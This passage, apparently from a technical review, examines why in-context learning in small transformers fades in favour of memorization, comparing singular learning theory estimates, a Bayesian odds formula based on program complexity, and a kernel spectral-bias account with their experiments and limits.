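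They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on lists of between 1 and 32,768 tasks, and one more on an endless supply of new tasks. Every network started from the same weights. Each longer list included all the shorter ones, so every list contained the same first task. Training ran for 150,000 steps without weight decay, so a penalty on large weights can't have caused the fading.

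Ridge regression faded with 16 to 128 tasks and lasted with 362 or more, which fits this order. With 182 and 256 tasks, the error on new tasks rose only partway after its minimum. The error reached its minimum after about 2,600 steps with 16 tasks, 9,200 with 64 and 14,700 with 128.

The rising error on new tasks doesn't measure how the networks handled their training tasks, so Carroll and colleagues gave about 2,200 saved versions of each network the same 512 sequences, all built from the shared first task. With 16 predictions per sequence, each version produced a list of 8,192 numbers. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the lists vary most, to draw every training run as a curve on one plane.

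One of the two directions followed the loss on the shared task. The other matched the difference between the memorizing predictor and ridge regression, although the analysis used neither formula. Networks with few tasks moved directly to the memorizing predictor. As the number of tasks increased, the curves bent further toward ridge before turning back, and above the threshold they went to ridge and stayed there. So the networks came close to ridge even on a task from their training list.

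The bends alone would be weak evidence, because principal component analysis produces smooth curves with turning points even from a random walk, and the two directions captured only 27.5% of the variation. Carroll and colleagues trust the bends because they coincide with the lowest error on new tasks. The second direction also depended most on predictions made after two to four examples, where the two predictors differ strongly.

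### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Nobody can measure a volume in 2.65 million dimensions directly, so Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC by sampling. Starting from a trained network, they repeatedly took a small gradient step and added random noise to the weights, along with a weak pull back toward the starting point. The noise moves the weights in all directions, while the gradient resists any movement that raises the loss. The estimate is

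$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average loss of the sampled weights} - \text{loss at the start}\big),$$

where $n\beta$ sets how strongly the loss counts against the noise. They used $n\beta = 30$, so an average rise in loss of 2 would give an LLC of 60.

A single weight shows why this works. If the loss is $aw^2$, the sampled values of $w$ spread out until their average loss is $1/(2n\beta)$, whether the curvature $a$ is large or small. Multiplying this average by $n\beta$ gives 1/2, as in the definition. A weight that doesn't affect the loss moves freely and adds nothing to the estimate.

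The LLC depends on the architecture, so the formulas for the two ideal predictors have no LLC of their own. Carroll and colleagues instead measured the LLC of networks at the end of training. Networks trained on few tasks had reached the memorizing solution, and those trained on many had reached ridge. A different Bayesian account, by Wurgaft and colleagues, ignores the weights and compares the predictors themselves.

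As expected, the LLC of the memorizing networks rose with the number of tasks and passed that of ridge near the point where fading begins. This is the best evidence for the theory in the regression task, because the LLC estimate doesn't use new tasks or the order in which solutions appear.

Above 32 tasks, the estimate stopped rising, which Carroll and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that these networks may not have fully approximated the memorizing predictor. If the estimates are right, a growing LLC gap can't explain why the turn toward memorizing came later with 128 tasks than with 32, so the shrinking loss gap would have to explain the delay. The theory's claim about high task diversity is also untested, because no network trained on 362 or more tasks reached the memorizing solution and they could not measure its LLC.

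The sampling also had not fully settled for the final versions of networks trained on few tasks, which represent the memorizing solution. One standard test suggested that most of the sampling runs were still drifting. Carroll and colleagues disregarded the test because the drifts were small, below 2% in 22 of the 25 cases they checked.

A switch from a simple to a complex solution should also make the LLC rise within a single training run. In some runs with relatively few tasks, the LLC jumped around the time the error on new tasks was lowest. In runs with more tasks where the simple solution faded, the jump was weaker or absent. Carroll and colleagues think a late decline in the LLC, which affected every network, may have hidden the jump.

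### Gradient descent is not a posterior

The weakest premise in this explanation is that a network during training behaves like a posterior as its sample size grows. A posterior assigns probability to all regions of parameter space, however far apart they are. Gradient descent updates a single setting of the weights using the slope of the loss at that point, so it may never reach a region with lower free energy, or may take a very long time to do so. A network also has to build each solution step by step, and the free energy formula has no term for the time this takes.

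A rough calculation for 128 tasks shows that we can't simply use the number of training sequences as $n$. The error on new tasks was lowest at step 14,700, after about 15 million sequences. With four examples in context, ridge regression leaves four of the eight dimensions undetermined, and with seven it leaves one. Each undetermined dimension adds about 1 to the squared error. With that many examples, the memorizing predictor has usually identified the task. Averaged over all 16 positions, the difference at these four alone makes the loss of ridge regression about 0.6 higher than that of the memorizing predictor.

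With a loss gap of 0.6 and $n$ equal to 15 million, the formula would favor ridge only if its LLC were lower by about 545,000. Under the estimator above, that would require a difference of about 18,000 in average loss, but a network that always predicts zero has a loss of only about 8. If training trades accuracy against complexity in this way, the tradeoff must shift far more slowly than the formula implies when $n$ is the number of sequences. Carroll and colleagues claim only a qualitative resemblance to the Bayesian calculation, and they did not use the measured gaps to predict when a network would switch.

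*Dynamical versus Bayesian phase transitions in a toy model of superposition* (Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes the most direct comparison between posteriors and training. It studies small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. During training, these networks moved between ways of encoding their inputs, and Carroll and colleagues describe these moves as consistent with Bayesian inference.

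Chen and colleagues distinguish a *Bayesian transition*, in which the posterior shifts between regions as the sample size grows, from a *dynamical transition*, in which a network in training moves from one plateau to another. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) set out the hypothesis that if training moves a network between two regions, the posterior should also shift between them at some sample size.

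This hypothesis allows for Bayesian transitions that never happen in training, so a network that stays at the ridge solution indefinitely would not contradict it. But the hypothesis doesn't predict whether or when a transition will happen.

### Free energy and waiting times

One way to predict the timing borrows from chemistry, where a reaction's rate depends exponentially on the energy barrier molecules have to cross. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether the time a network takes to change solutions depends exponentially on the change in free energy.

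The first test trained 500 small networks on addition modulo 53, using 40% of the possible sums, and 168 of the networks grokked. The logarithm of the time between memorizing and generalizing showed a consistent linear trend against the change in free energy. Lakkapragada interprets this trend as support, but the change in free energy explained little of the variation in that time.

The second test used 60 autoencoders of the type Chen and colleagues had studied. The trend had the opposite slope, and it reversed again under a simpler method of detecting transitions. Lakkapragada called this result inconclusive.

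Neither test measured a barrier, so the weak results don't rule out a relation between barriers and waiting times. The change in free energy compares the start and end of a transition, whereas the chemical law depends on the height of the barrier between them. Two transitions with the same change in free energy could take very different times if only one had to cross a high ridge in the loss. Lakkapragada leaves the measurement of barriers to future work.

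### Stages in reinforcement learning

Elliott and colleagues extended the free energy formula to reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards instead of correct answers. They replaced the loss with the *regret*, which is the best achievable expected reward minus the expected reward of the network's current policy. The switching condition is the same except that the regret gap replaces the loss gap.

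Their network controls a mouse that has to find a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was always in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. Training typically passed through three stages:

| What the mouse does | Average estimated LLC |
|---|---|
| Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
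| Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

Regret dropped sharply at each change of stage, while the LLC rose. These are averages over 25 training runs in a setting that Elliott and colleagues chose because it most often produced two clear transitions. In some other settings, the mouse skipped the middle stage. The choice of setting affects how common such clear stages are more than it affects whether regret falls and the LLC rises.

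The theory predicts that the LLC rises as performance improves, but observing this rise doesn't distinguish the Bayesian explanation from others. The later policy takes the mouse to the cheese, so it has to respond to the cheese's position, which the earlier policy ignores. We would expect this to require more precise weights under almost any theory. A sharper test would use the measured gaps in regret and LLC to predict when each stage ends.

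The early policies also differ from in-context learning in that the network loses no useful ability when they are replaced. The mouse's later policies do better on the whole range of cheese positions, whereas in-context learning gives correct answers on new items that the later solution gets wrong.

The main theorem assumes that no sequence of moves does better than the optimal policy is expected to do from the same starting point. This holds in the grid, where each move has a fixed result, but can fail when results depend on chance. For a stage whose policy is not optimal, the formula also requires a condition on the variance of the regret estimates, which has to be checked separately. Elliott and colleagues leave open how their posterior relates to gradient descent.

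### Changing complexity through the data

Wang and Murfet tried to change which solution a network learns by changing the solutions' LLCs. They trained transformers to judge whether sequences of parentheses are correctly nested. The training data contained no incorrectly nested sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, such as ")(". A network could therefore score perfectly either by checking the nesting or by counting the two kinds of parentheses. When two solutions have the same loss, the free energy formula favors the one with the lower LLC at any sample size.

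To find examples that would affect the two LLCs differently, Wang and Murfet measured how each solution's LLC changes when a given training example gets extra weight. This response is called a *susceptibility*, a term from physics for how strongly a system reacts to a small outside change. They then generated more examples of the kinds whose susceptibilities differed most between the two solutions, and trained 100 networks on each version of the data.

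The first kind was correctly nested except for an extra pair of closing parentheses at the end. Adding these examples raised the LLC of the nesting solution but barely changed the LLC of the counting solution. All 100 networks then learned to count. They averaged 0.4% accuracy on the excluded sequences, where only the nesting rule is right, compared with 31% for networks trained on the original data.

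The second kind of example had almost equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. Wang and Murfet expected these examples to raise the LLC of the counting solution. Instead, the LLCs of both solutions fell, and the nesting solution's fell further. This still favored nesting relative to counting, and average accuracy on the excluded sequences rose to 50%. Wang and Murfet suggest that their calculation, which is exact only for very small changes to the data, may have been inaccurate for changes this large.

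These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation between LLC and training stage, because Wang and Murfet changed the data and the rule the networks learned shifted with the relative LLCs both times. But new examples also change the gradients, and therefore how fast a network learns each rule. Sequences that are almost correctly nested, for example, might make the nesting rule slower to learn. The results are consistent with a preference for low complexity, but they do not rule out learning speed as the explanation. The experiments also compare solutions with equal loss, so they test only the complexity term of the formula and not the shift from a simple solution to an accurate one.

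Wang and Murfet also used susceptibilities to control the formation of induction circuits in a language model with 3 million parameters. They identified tokens associated with phrases that repeat earlier text and changed the weight of those tokens in the loss. Quadrupling the weight made the circuit form sooner, while ignoring the tokens almost prevented it from forming. This shows that susceptibilities can locate the data a circuit depends on. It is weaker evidence that training acts like a posterior, since any theory would predict that ignoring repeated phrases hinders an induction circuit.

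Wang and Murfet treat the match between gradient descent and the posterior as a hypothesis, and cite some theoretical and experimental support for it. Levine writes that singular learning theory gives a precise answer for Bayesian prediction, but calls it a central open question whether the theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

### Switches that lower complexity

Grokking is a different problem because the later solution is simpler than the earlier one and fits the training data equally well. When the losses are equal, the free energy difference is $\Delta\lambda\log n$, which favors the simpler solution at every sample size above one. If the simpler solution also had a lower loss, the free energy would favor it even more strongly. As data accumulate, the two leading terms can therefore cause a switch from a simple solution to a complex one, but never the reverse.

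Carroll and colleagues point out that the smaller terms in the formula could produce such a switch. Suppose the memorized solution has an LLC that is higher by 20, but constant terms lower its free energy by 100. The posterior then favors the memorized solution until $20\log n$ exceeds 100, at about 148 samples, and favors the general solution after that. But these constants depend on details such as the prior plausibility of the weights. Until someone measures them in a network that groks, one could adjust them to fit almost any switching time.

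The comparison between training time and sample size also fits grokking experiments poorly. The network trains repeatedly on the same limited set of sums, so the posterior for that dataset stays the same while the network changes, and something other than new data must drive the switch.

Complexity can also fall while behavior stays nearly constant. In the reinforcement learning runs, the LLC declined slowly after the mouse had learned to go straight to the cheese, even though its policy barely changed. If the lower values reflect simpler arrangements of the weights, a posterior would have favored those arrangements from the start, whereas gradient descent took time to reach them. This slow movement resembles a network's late drift along solutions with equal loss. That drift depends on the noise and step size of training, which do not appear in the free energy formula.

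## Pretraining as a rational choice between predictors

Carroll and colleagues could measure complexity only in trained networks. In 2025, Wurgaft and colleagues built a Bayesian account that does not use the network's weights. They measured how complex each predictor is when written as a computer program, which let them predict a network's outputs numerically.

### Rational analysis

The approach comes from *rational analysis*, a framework John R. Anderson introduced in cognitive science to explain a learner's behavior as the best response to its environment, given its goal and limited resources. For a neural network, the environment is the training data, the goal is a low loss, and the limits are the biases of the architecture and training algorithm. Researchers work out what an ideal learner with those limits would do and check whether the network does the same, without needing to know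 how the network does it.

Wurgaft and colleagues applied this to small transformers trained on three kinds of task:

- *Balls and urns.* Each task is an urn with its own proportions of 8, 12 or 16 types of ball, and the network predicts the type of the next ball drawn.
- *Linear regression.* Each task is a hidden vector, as in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues.
- *Classification.* Each task is a single item with one of two labels. The context contains many items with their labels, and the query is a noisy version of one of them. The memorizing predictor ignores the context and compares the query with every item in the training set. The generalizing predictor compares it with the items in the context and favors the labels of the closest ones.

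For each setup, they trained 11 networks on between 4 and 4,096 tasks, usually for 100,000 steps. They compared each network's predictions, $h$, with those of the memorizing predictor $M$ and the generalizing predictor $G$ using the *relative distance*

$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac12\left(1+\frac{d(h,G)-d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right),$$

where $d$ measures how much two sets of predictions differ. Suppose $G$ and $M$ are 1 apart. A network 0.3 from $G$ and 0.7 from $M$ has a relative distance of 0.3. But so does a network 0.8 from $G$ and 1.2 from $M$, which resembles neither. The measure is therefore informative only if the network's predictions lie roughly between those of the two predictors, and Wurgaft and colleagues also report the separate distances.

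### The odds formula

The account treats the network as a Bayesian learner that is unsure which predictor is right and averages their predictions:

$$h = p\,M + (1-p)\,G.$$

The weight $p$ is the probability of the memorizing predictor $M$ given the training data so far. It changes during training but is the same for every input. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the odds $p/(1-p)$ is the sum of a term for how much better $M$ has predicted the data and a term for how plausible $M$ was beforehand.

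For an ideal learner, the first term would be the number of training samples times $\Delta L$, which is how much $G$'s loss exceeds $M$'s. Real networks learn less from each sample, especially late in training. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that the loss approaches its final value as a power law, so that the excess after $n$ steps is $A/n^\alpha$. They add up this excess over $N$ steps and divide by the predictor's loss to get an effective number of samples. Since the sum of $1/n^\alpha$ grows as $N^{1-\alpha}$, the effective number is $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$, where $\gamma$ combines the constants. At $\alpha = 0.5$, quadrupling the number of steps only doubles the effective number of samples.

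For the second term, they assume that networks prefer simple solutions. The *Kolmogorov complexity* $K$ of a predictor is the length in bits of the shortest program that implements it. They set the prior probability of each predictor proportional to $2^{-K^\beta}$, where $\beta$ allows for the difference between writing a program and implementing it in a transformer. The log odds are then

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L \;-\; \ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\big),$$

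and $p = 1/(1+e^{-\eta})$.

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimated it by compression. For each predictor, they bundled the Python code with any data it needs, such as the full table of training urns. They compressed the bundle with four standard programs and took the smallest result. The memorizing predictor's bundle grows with the number of tasks, while the generalizing predictor's does not. The bundles excluded shared software libraries, although some library operations may be much harder than others for a transformer to implement.

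The losses and compressed sizes come from the predictors themselves, so only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ have to be fitted. The value of $\alpha$ comes from a fit to the network's predictions, not from the loss curve. $\gamma$ is held constant across task diversities, although in the derivation it depends on the predictor's loss, which varies with the number of tasks. The three numbers are therefore best read as fitted constants rather than direct measurements of how the network learns.

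### A reversal during training

Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.25$, $\gamma = 1$ and the loss gap is 0.05. Let the generalizing program take 10,000 bits and the memorizing program 50,625 bits, including its list of tasks. Raised to the power $\beta$, these become 10 and 15, so the complexity term is $5\ln 2$, or about 3.47.

| Training steps | Loss term | Log odds | Weight on memorizing |
|---|---|---|---|
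| 100 | 0.50 | −2.97 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 1.58 | −1.88 | 13% |
| 4,800 | 3.46 | 0 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 5.00 | 1.53 | 82% |
| 40,000 | 10.00 | 6.53 | 99.9% |

The complexity term stays the same while the evidence for memorizing builds up, so the preference reverses at about 4,800 steps. The weight on memorizing rises gradually, from 10% at about 640 steps to 90% at about 12,800, so the formula can describe a network that spends much of its training between the two predictors. In the earlier examples from singular learning theory, the switch was almost instantaneous because the free energies were so large.

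Raventós and colleagues called generalization in this task "non-Bayesian" because the memorizing predictor is optimal for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the term, since generalizing can be the Bayesian choice for a learner that starts out preferring simple predictors.

The timing depends heavily on the exponents. The network in the example would switch after only 69 steps with $\alpha = 0$, and after about 320 billion with $\beta = 1$. In Wurgaft and colleagues' fits, memorizing also came much too fast without $\alpha$, and the complexity penalty was far too strong without $\beta$.

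The need for $\beta$ weakens the theoretical justification for the prior. A theorem in algorithmic information theory relates a program's length to its probability through $2^{-K}$. In the example, this would make the generalizing predictor $2^{40{,}625}$ times as probable as the memorizing one before training. With $\beta = 0.25$, it is only 32 times as probable. The theorem supports a preference for short programs, but the strength of that preference comes from fitting $\beta$.

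### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on 72 combinations of task, context length, number of dimensions and MLP width. Each combination provided a grid of training steps and task diversities from 11 networks. They fitted the three parameters to 80% of the grid and kept the other 20% for testing.

The formula matched the networks' predictions closely, including at the grid points left out of the fit. On average, it explained 97% of the variation in regression, had an agreement of 0.92 in classification, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 in the urn task. Rank correlation measures how well the formula reproduces the order of values, not their exact sizes. The calculated weight on memorizing also had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 with the relative distance in each kind of task, although the fit did not use the relative distance.

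Park and colleagues also described a network's outputs as a weighted average of algorithms, but they fitted new weights at every point in training. For one of these grids, that would often take more than 900 numbers. The odds formula takes three and can predict the weights at points not used to fit it.

However, the test points came from the same grids as the fitted points, so they mainly show that the formula can predict results between known ones. Predicting the results of much longer training or much greater diversity is harder. The fits also cover only sequences from training tasks, while the usual sign of fading is rising error on new tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues measured that error separately and call extending the model to new tasks an important next step.

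### Time to fading

Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of steps at which the two predictors have equal weight:

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta})}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

More tasks make the memorizing program longer and the loss gap smaller, and both changes delay the switch. In the example, doubling the number of tasks raises the complexity term to 5.12.

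| List of tasks | Loss gap | Steps to equal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.05 | 4,800 |
| Doubled | 0.05 | 10,500 |
| Doubled | 0.025 | 41,900 |

Wurgaft and colleagues predicted that the time to fading grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. This prediction depends on the fitted parameters and the loss gap as well as the form of the equation. With the example's parameters and a constant loss gap, doubling the number of tasks a second time would slightly less than double the time to fading. The steep growth in the example therefore comes mainly from the shrinking loss gap, which would also delay fading in many theories with no complexity term.

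Wurgaft and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks on up to 128 urns for 100,000 steps, on 256 urns for 2 million steps, and on 512 urns for 10 million. The time to fading grew faster than linearly with the number of urns, and the predictions were generally accurate except for the last two observed times. They attribute this discrepancy to slower progress toward memorizing late in training. Such a slowdown would itself make the growth steeper, so those two results support the general trend more than the formula.

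Gibson and colleagues, whose team included one of the authors of the 2025 paper, later measured a similar delay in their Markov-chain task. They recorded the time between a network's first use of the generalizing solution and the point at which its training loss fell below what that solution can achieve. Apart from a linear term in the fit, this time was proportional to

$$(7{,}000-K)^{-2},$$

where $K$ is now the number of training chains. On this part of the fit, 4,000 chains take four times as long as 1,000, and 6,000 chains take 36 times as long.

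This confirms the steep growth but suggests a different limit. The odds formula gives a finite time to fading for any finite number of tasks, because the memorizing predictor always has a slightly lower loss, whereas the fit by Gibson and colleagues gives an infinite time at about 7,000 chains. In a simplified model of the memorizing circuit, removing one hidden layer from the MLP that turns a chain's identity into predictions cut the corresponding limit tenfold. Removing the layer doesn't change the loss or compressed size of either predictor, so the odds formula could account for the drop only through different fitted parameters. Similarly, Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks with wider MLP layers memorized more readily, and that the fitted $\beta$ fell exponentially with width.

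### The choice of candidates

The formula divides all the probability between two predictors that the researchers chose in advance, so it cannot identify a third. Early in training, when the network has seen almost no data, the formula puts nearly all the weight on the generalizing predictor if that is the simpler one, even though the network cannot generalize yet. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore apply the formula only after a *two-hypotheses threshold*, when the best mixture of the two predictors already approximates the network well. This excludes the period when the network learns to generalize, which Nguyen and Reddy's race condition describes.

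Wurgaft and colleagues reply that alternatives, such as always predicting the average, soon become worse descriptions of the network. They expect the account to extend easily to the four algorithms in the Markov-chain task. A fuller version might also explain the early phase, since a program that always predicts the average is simpler than either candidate.

A reasonable list of candidates can still be wrong. In the handwritten-character experiments, context-constrained in-weights learning took over in the two-layer network, but a reasonable list made before 2025 would have left this strategy out.

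### Similar outputs from different mechanisms

Even with the right candidate predictors, a good fit to the network's outputs does not identify the mechanism that produces them. Gibson and colleagues forced the second attention layer of their transformer to attend equally to every position, which prevented the network from forming an induction circuit. If the network was wide enough, it still showed the usual phases of memorizing and generalizing. It could generalize by compressing the whole sequence into a single vector, from which the MLP read the transition probabilities. A theory based on the predictors alone would describe the original and modified networks identically, though they generalize by different mechanisms.

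Wurgaft and colleagues accept this limit, saying that they intentionally leave open how training produces the tradeoff and how the weights combine the two solutions. They see their account as explaining the forces behind the competition between circuits that other researchers have found, and they regard its predictive success as evidence that the abstraction is faithful. The account's advantage is that it covers networks with different mechanisms.

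### Complexity or learning speed

The complexity term might be a proxy for learning speed. A longer list of tasks needs a longer program, but it also takes a network longer to memorize, and either fact would delay memorization as task diversity increases. The effect of MLP width is equally ambiguous, because a wider network could be less biased toward simplicity or could just memorize in fewer steps.

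When Gibson and colleagues slowed the formation of the induction circuit, the number of chains needed for generalization roughly doubled. The loss and program length of each predictor stayed the same, so the odds formula with fixed parameters would predict no change. Wurgaft and colleagues say that their fitted parameters depend on the network's learning dynamics, so refitting them might absorb the effect, but the parameters would then reflect differences in speed. The experiment also tested whether generalization appears at all, which the odds formula does not cover well, rather than how long it lasts.

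Turnbull and Simon changed when memorization began without changing the number of tasks. They trained 12-layer transformers on lists of 256 regression tasks. The lists differed mainly in *kurtosis*, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are compared with those of a normal distribution. Reducing the lists' excess kurtosis delayed memorization, and removing it prevented memorization during the experiment. Program length does not obviously explain this, since each list contains the same number of vectors. The loss gap might, although Turnbull and Simon report that the memorizing predictors for the different lists had only slightly different errors on new tasks. The odds formula uses the gap on training tasks, so a full test would have to compare those gaps too.

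The compression measure also failed in one of the original settings. In three classification experiments with 16-dimensional items, networks trained on only a few items had a strong tendency to memorize them. The two programs had about the same compressed size and similar losses, so the formula did not predict this. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalizing program by five in these cases, but the formula still sometimes gave memorizing too little weight. They call this a limitation and suggest replacing program length with the number of effective parameters a transformer needs for each solution.

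The learning rate causes a further problem. According to the formula, a network should eventually rely entirely on the memorizing predictor if that predictor has a lower loss, but at a constant learning rate the relative distance often leveled off before reaching 1. Wurgaft and colleagues compare this with a sampling method that finds the best solution more reliably when its randomness decreases slowly. Gradually lowering the learning rate brought some networks closer to the predicted path, and the long urn runs used such a schedule.

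The improvement depended on the training settings. In regression, it appeared when the learning rate rose to its maximum over the first 500 steps, but not when it rose over 5,000. In longer urn runs, the leveling off returned. The learning rate schedule changes neither the loss nor the complexity of the two predictors, so how far a network moves toward memorizing must also depend on how it is trained. Wurgaft and colleagues concede that their current assumptions do not explain this departure from the Bayesian optimum.

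## Fading without competing mechanisms: one function learned in stages

Wurgaft and colleagues describe a network as moving from one predictor to another. Turnbull and Simon argue that, in linear regression, the two predictors are stages in learning a single function. A learner that has learned only the simplest parts of the memorizing predictor behaves roughly like ridge regression. In-context learning (ICL) on new tasks fades because the learner then learns the rest. They derived this from kernel regression, a method with fixed features and no circuits that could compete.

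### Learning a function one component at a time

A *kernel* $K(z,z')$ is a formula for how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression predicts the answer for a new input $z$ by adding up its similarities to the $n$ training inputs, each with its own weight:

$$\hat f(z)=\sum_{m=1}^{n} a_m\,K(z,z_m).$$

Training adjusts only the weights $a_m$. In the regression task, each input $z$ is a whole context, including the examples, their targets and the query.

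Every kernel has a set of basic functions called *eigenfunctions*, and we can write any function it can learn as a sum of them. If we average an eigenfunction over the data, weighting each point by its similarity to $z$, we get the same function back, multiplied by a constant called its *eigenvalue*:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z'}\big[K(z,z')\,\phi_i(z')\big]=\lambda_i\,\phi_i(z).$$

The eigenvalue determines how soon kernel regression learns that component of its target. To a good approximation, the fraction it has learned is

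$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\zeta},$$

where $\zeta$ falls as the number of training samples grows. Suppose three components have eigenvalues of 1, 0.1 and 0.001. When $\zeta$ is 0.01, the method has learned 99%, 91% and 9% of them. When $\zeta$ has fallen to 0.0001, it has learned over 99% of the first two and 91% of the third.

This preference for components with large eigenvalues is called *spectral bias*. The term comes from *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), which found that networks learn slowly varying patterns before rapidly varying ones. *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (2022) describes the broader meaning, a bias toward the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proved that a network in the kernel regime learns each component at a rate set by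 its eigenvalue, so it learns those with larger eigenvalues first.

### Ridge regression as a simplified memorizer

Kernel regression on this task has only one target, the memorizing predictor, which gives the average answer among training sequences with the same context. That average is the best prediction from a context, so kernel regression memorizes when data is unlimited. To explain why it generalizes first, we need to know what a partly learned memorizing predictor looks like.

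The earlier example with two training tasks, +1 and −1, shows this in one dimension. The context holds one observation at $x=1$, with a noise variance of 0.25. The memorizing estimate of the task is then $\tanh(4y)$, an S-shaped curve that stays close to +1 or −1 except when $y$ is near zero. The straight line that best fits this curve on the training data is $0.8y$, which is exactly the ridge estimate. The best fit that also allows a cubic term is about $1.226y-0.198y^3$. At $y=0.6$, the three estimates are as follows:

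| Estimate | Value | Error if the task is new ($w=0.5$) | Error if it is training task +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (ridge) | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| With cubic term | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Full memorizing curve | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

Each step toward the full curve improves the answer on the training task and worsens it on the new one. A learner that starts with the straight line and adds the bends later will generalize and then memorize, even though it is fitting the same curve throughout.

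The straight line matches ridge regression because its slope depends only on the mean and variance of the training tasks. These tasks, +1 and −1, have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the same as the normal distribution that ridge regression assumes. The cubic term depends on fourth-order statistics, which reflect that every training task is exactly +1 or −1. If the tasks followed a normal distribution, the cubic term would be zero.

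Turnbull and Simon proved a general version of this. If we replace the list of training tasks with a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance, the memorizing predictor becomes ridge regression with that mean and covariance. The rest of the memorizing predictor comes from higher-order statistics, such as skewness and kurtosis, which are zero for a normal distribution but not for a finite random list.

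### The three phases

To find the order of learning, Turnbull and Simon calculated the eigenfunctions of *rotation-invariant* kernels, which measure the similarity of two inputs using only their lengths and the angle between them. The eigenfunctions are approximately polynomials in the numbers that make up the context, and those of higher degree have smaller eigenvalues. They have not proved in general the approximations used in this calculation, but its results agreed well with eigenfunctions computed numerically for four kernels.

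Only odd degrees contribute to the memorizing predictor:

| Degree | What it adds to the prediction | New statistic of the training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The average training task, whatever the context | Mean |
| 3 | An estimate of the task from the examples | Covariance |
| 5 | A first correction toward the training tasks | Skewness |
| 7 | A further correction | Kurtosis |

The degree-three component uses the sum $\sum_j y_j x_j$. Since $y_j$ is $w^\top x_j$ plus noise, each product $y_j x_j$ points on average in the direction of the hidden task $w$. The sum therefore estimates the task without using the list.

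Turnbull and Simon worked through a case with five dimensions, seven examples per context and 16 training tasks. In the first phase, kernel regression learns only the average of these tasks and applies it to every query.

In the second phase, the model learns the degree-three component, and error on new tasks falls to its minimum. An ordinary rotation-invariant kernel needs about $L^2d^2/2$ samples for this (about 600 here), where $L$ is the number of examples and $d$ the number of dimensions. It must first learn about that many degree-two components because they have larger eigenvalues, even though the target does not contain them.

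Ignoring noise, the average estimate of the task at the end of this phase is

$$\hat w \approx \bar w+\frac{L}{L+d+1}\,(w-\bar w),$$

where $\bar w$ is the average training task. With seven examples in five dimensions, the estimate goes only 54% of the way from the average task to the true one. With 96 examples in three dimensions, it goes 96% of the way. The truncated predictor is therefore a rough version of ridge regression when contexts are short.

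In the third phase, components of degree five and above pull the estimate toward the nearest training task. Error on new tasks rises, while error on the training tasks keeps falling.

The measurements for this case match the theory closely but stop at 50,000 samples, before the third phase. Turnbull and Simon calculated the later rise instead of measuring it, and extended the calculation to a trillion samples. They also made the experiment easier by using a kernel without even-degree components and standardizing the inputs within each context.

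The third phase appeared in a two-layer network whose first layer was random and fixed, so only its output weights could change. This network approximates kernel regression but can train on far more data. It learned eight tasks in four dimensions from more than three billion sequences. Error on new tasks was lowest once the network had learned the degree-three component, and rose after about 10 million sequences as it learned the degree-five component.

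Error in kernel regression can also rise because of variance, meaning that the fitted function depends too much on the particular training sample (*Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, 2020). Variance would also increase the error on training tasks, but this error fell throughout in both the theory and the kernel experiments.

### The shape of the task list

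The theory predicts that changing the higher-order statistics of the training tasks will change when a model memorizes them, even if the number of tasks stays the same. Turnbull and Simon therefore varied the kurtosis of their lists of 256 tasks. The tasks were eight-dimensional, with 16 examples per context. They trained transformers, which can learn their own features, for 300,000 steps of 64 sequences each, without weight decay.

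They adjusted every list to have a mean of zero and equal variance in all directions. Two of the three lists were also symmetric, consisting of 128 tasks and their negatives, which removes skewness and all other odd-order statistics.

| List of 256 tasks | Size of skewness | Size of excess kurtosis | Memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random normal draws | About 1.6 | 5.2 to 5.7 | Began first |
| Symmetric, reduced kurtosis | 0 | 2.39 | Began later |
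| Symmetric, kurtosis removed | 0 | At most 0.002 | Did not begin |

All three transformers first approached ridge regression. The best comparison is between the two symmetric lists, because the random list differs from them in skewness as well as kurtosis. A symmetric list with the pre-reduction kurtosis of 7.95 would have separated the effects of skewness and kurtosis.

The transformers memorized the symmetric lists later or not at all, even though these lists should be easier to store. A network needs to store only 128 tasks and a rule for reversing them. This result counts against explanations in which the amount of information to be stored determines how long memorization takes.

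Turnbull and Simon conclude that generalization depends on how closely the training tasks follow a normal distribution, "not how many there are". Raventós and colleagues had found that it depends on the number of tasks, but they drew their tasks at random. In a random sample of $M$ tasks, the higher-order statistics shrink roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$, so quadrupling the number of tasks halves them. Adding tasks could therefore have mattered because it brought the sample closer to a normal distribution.

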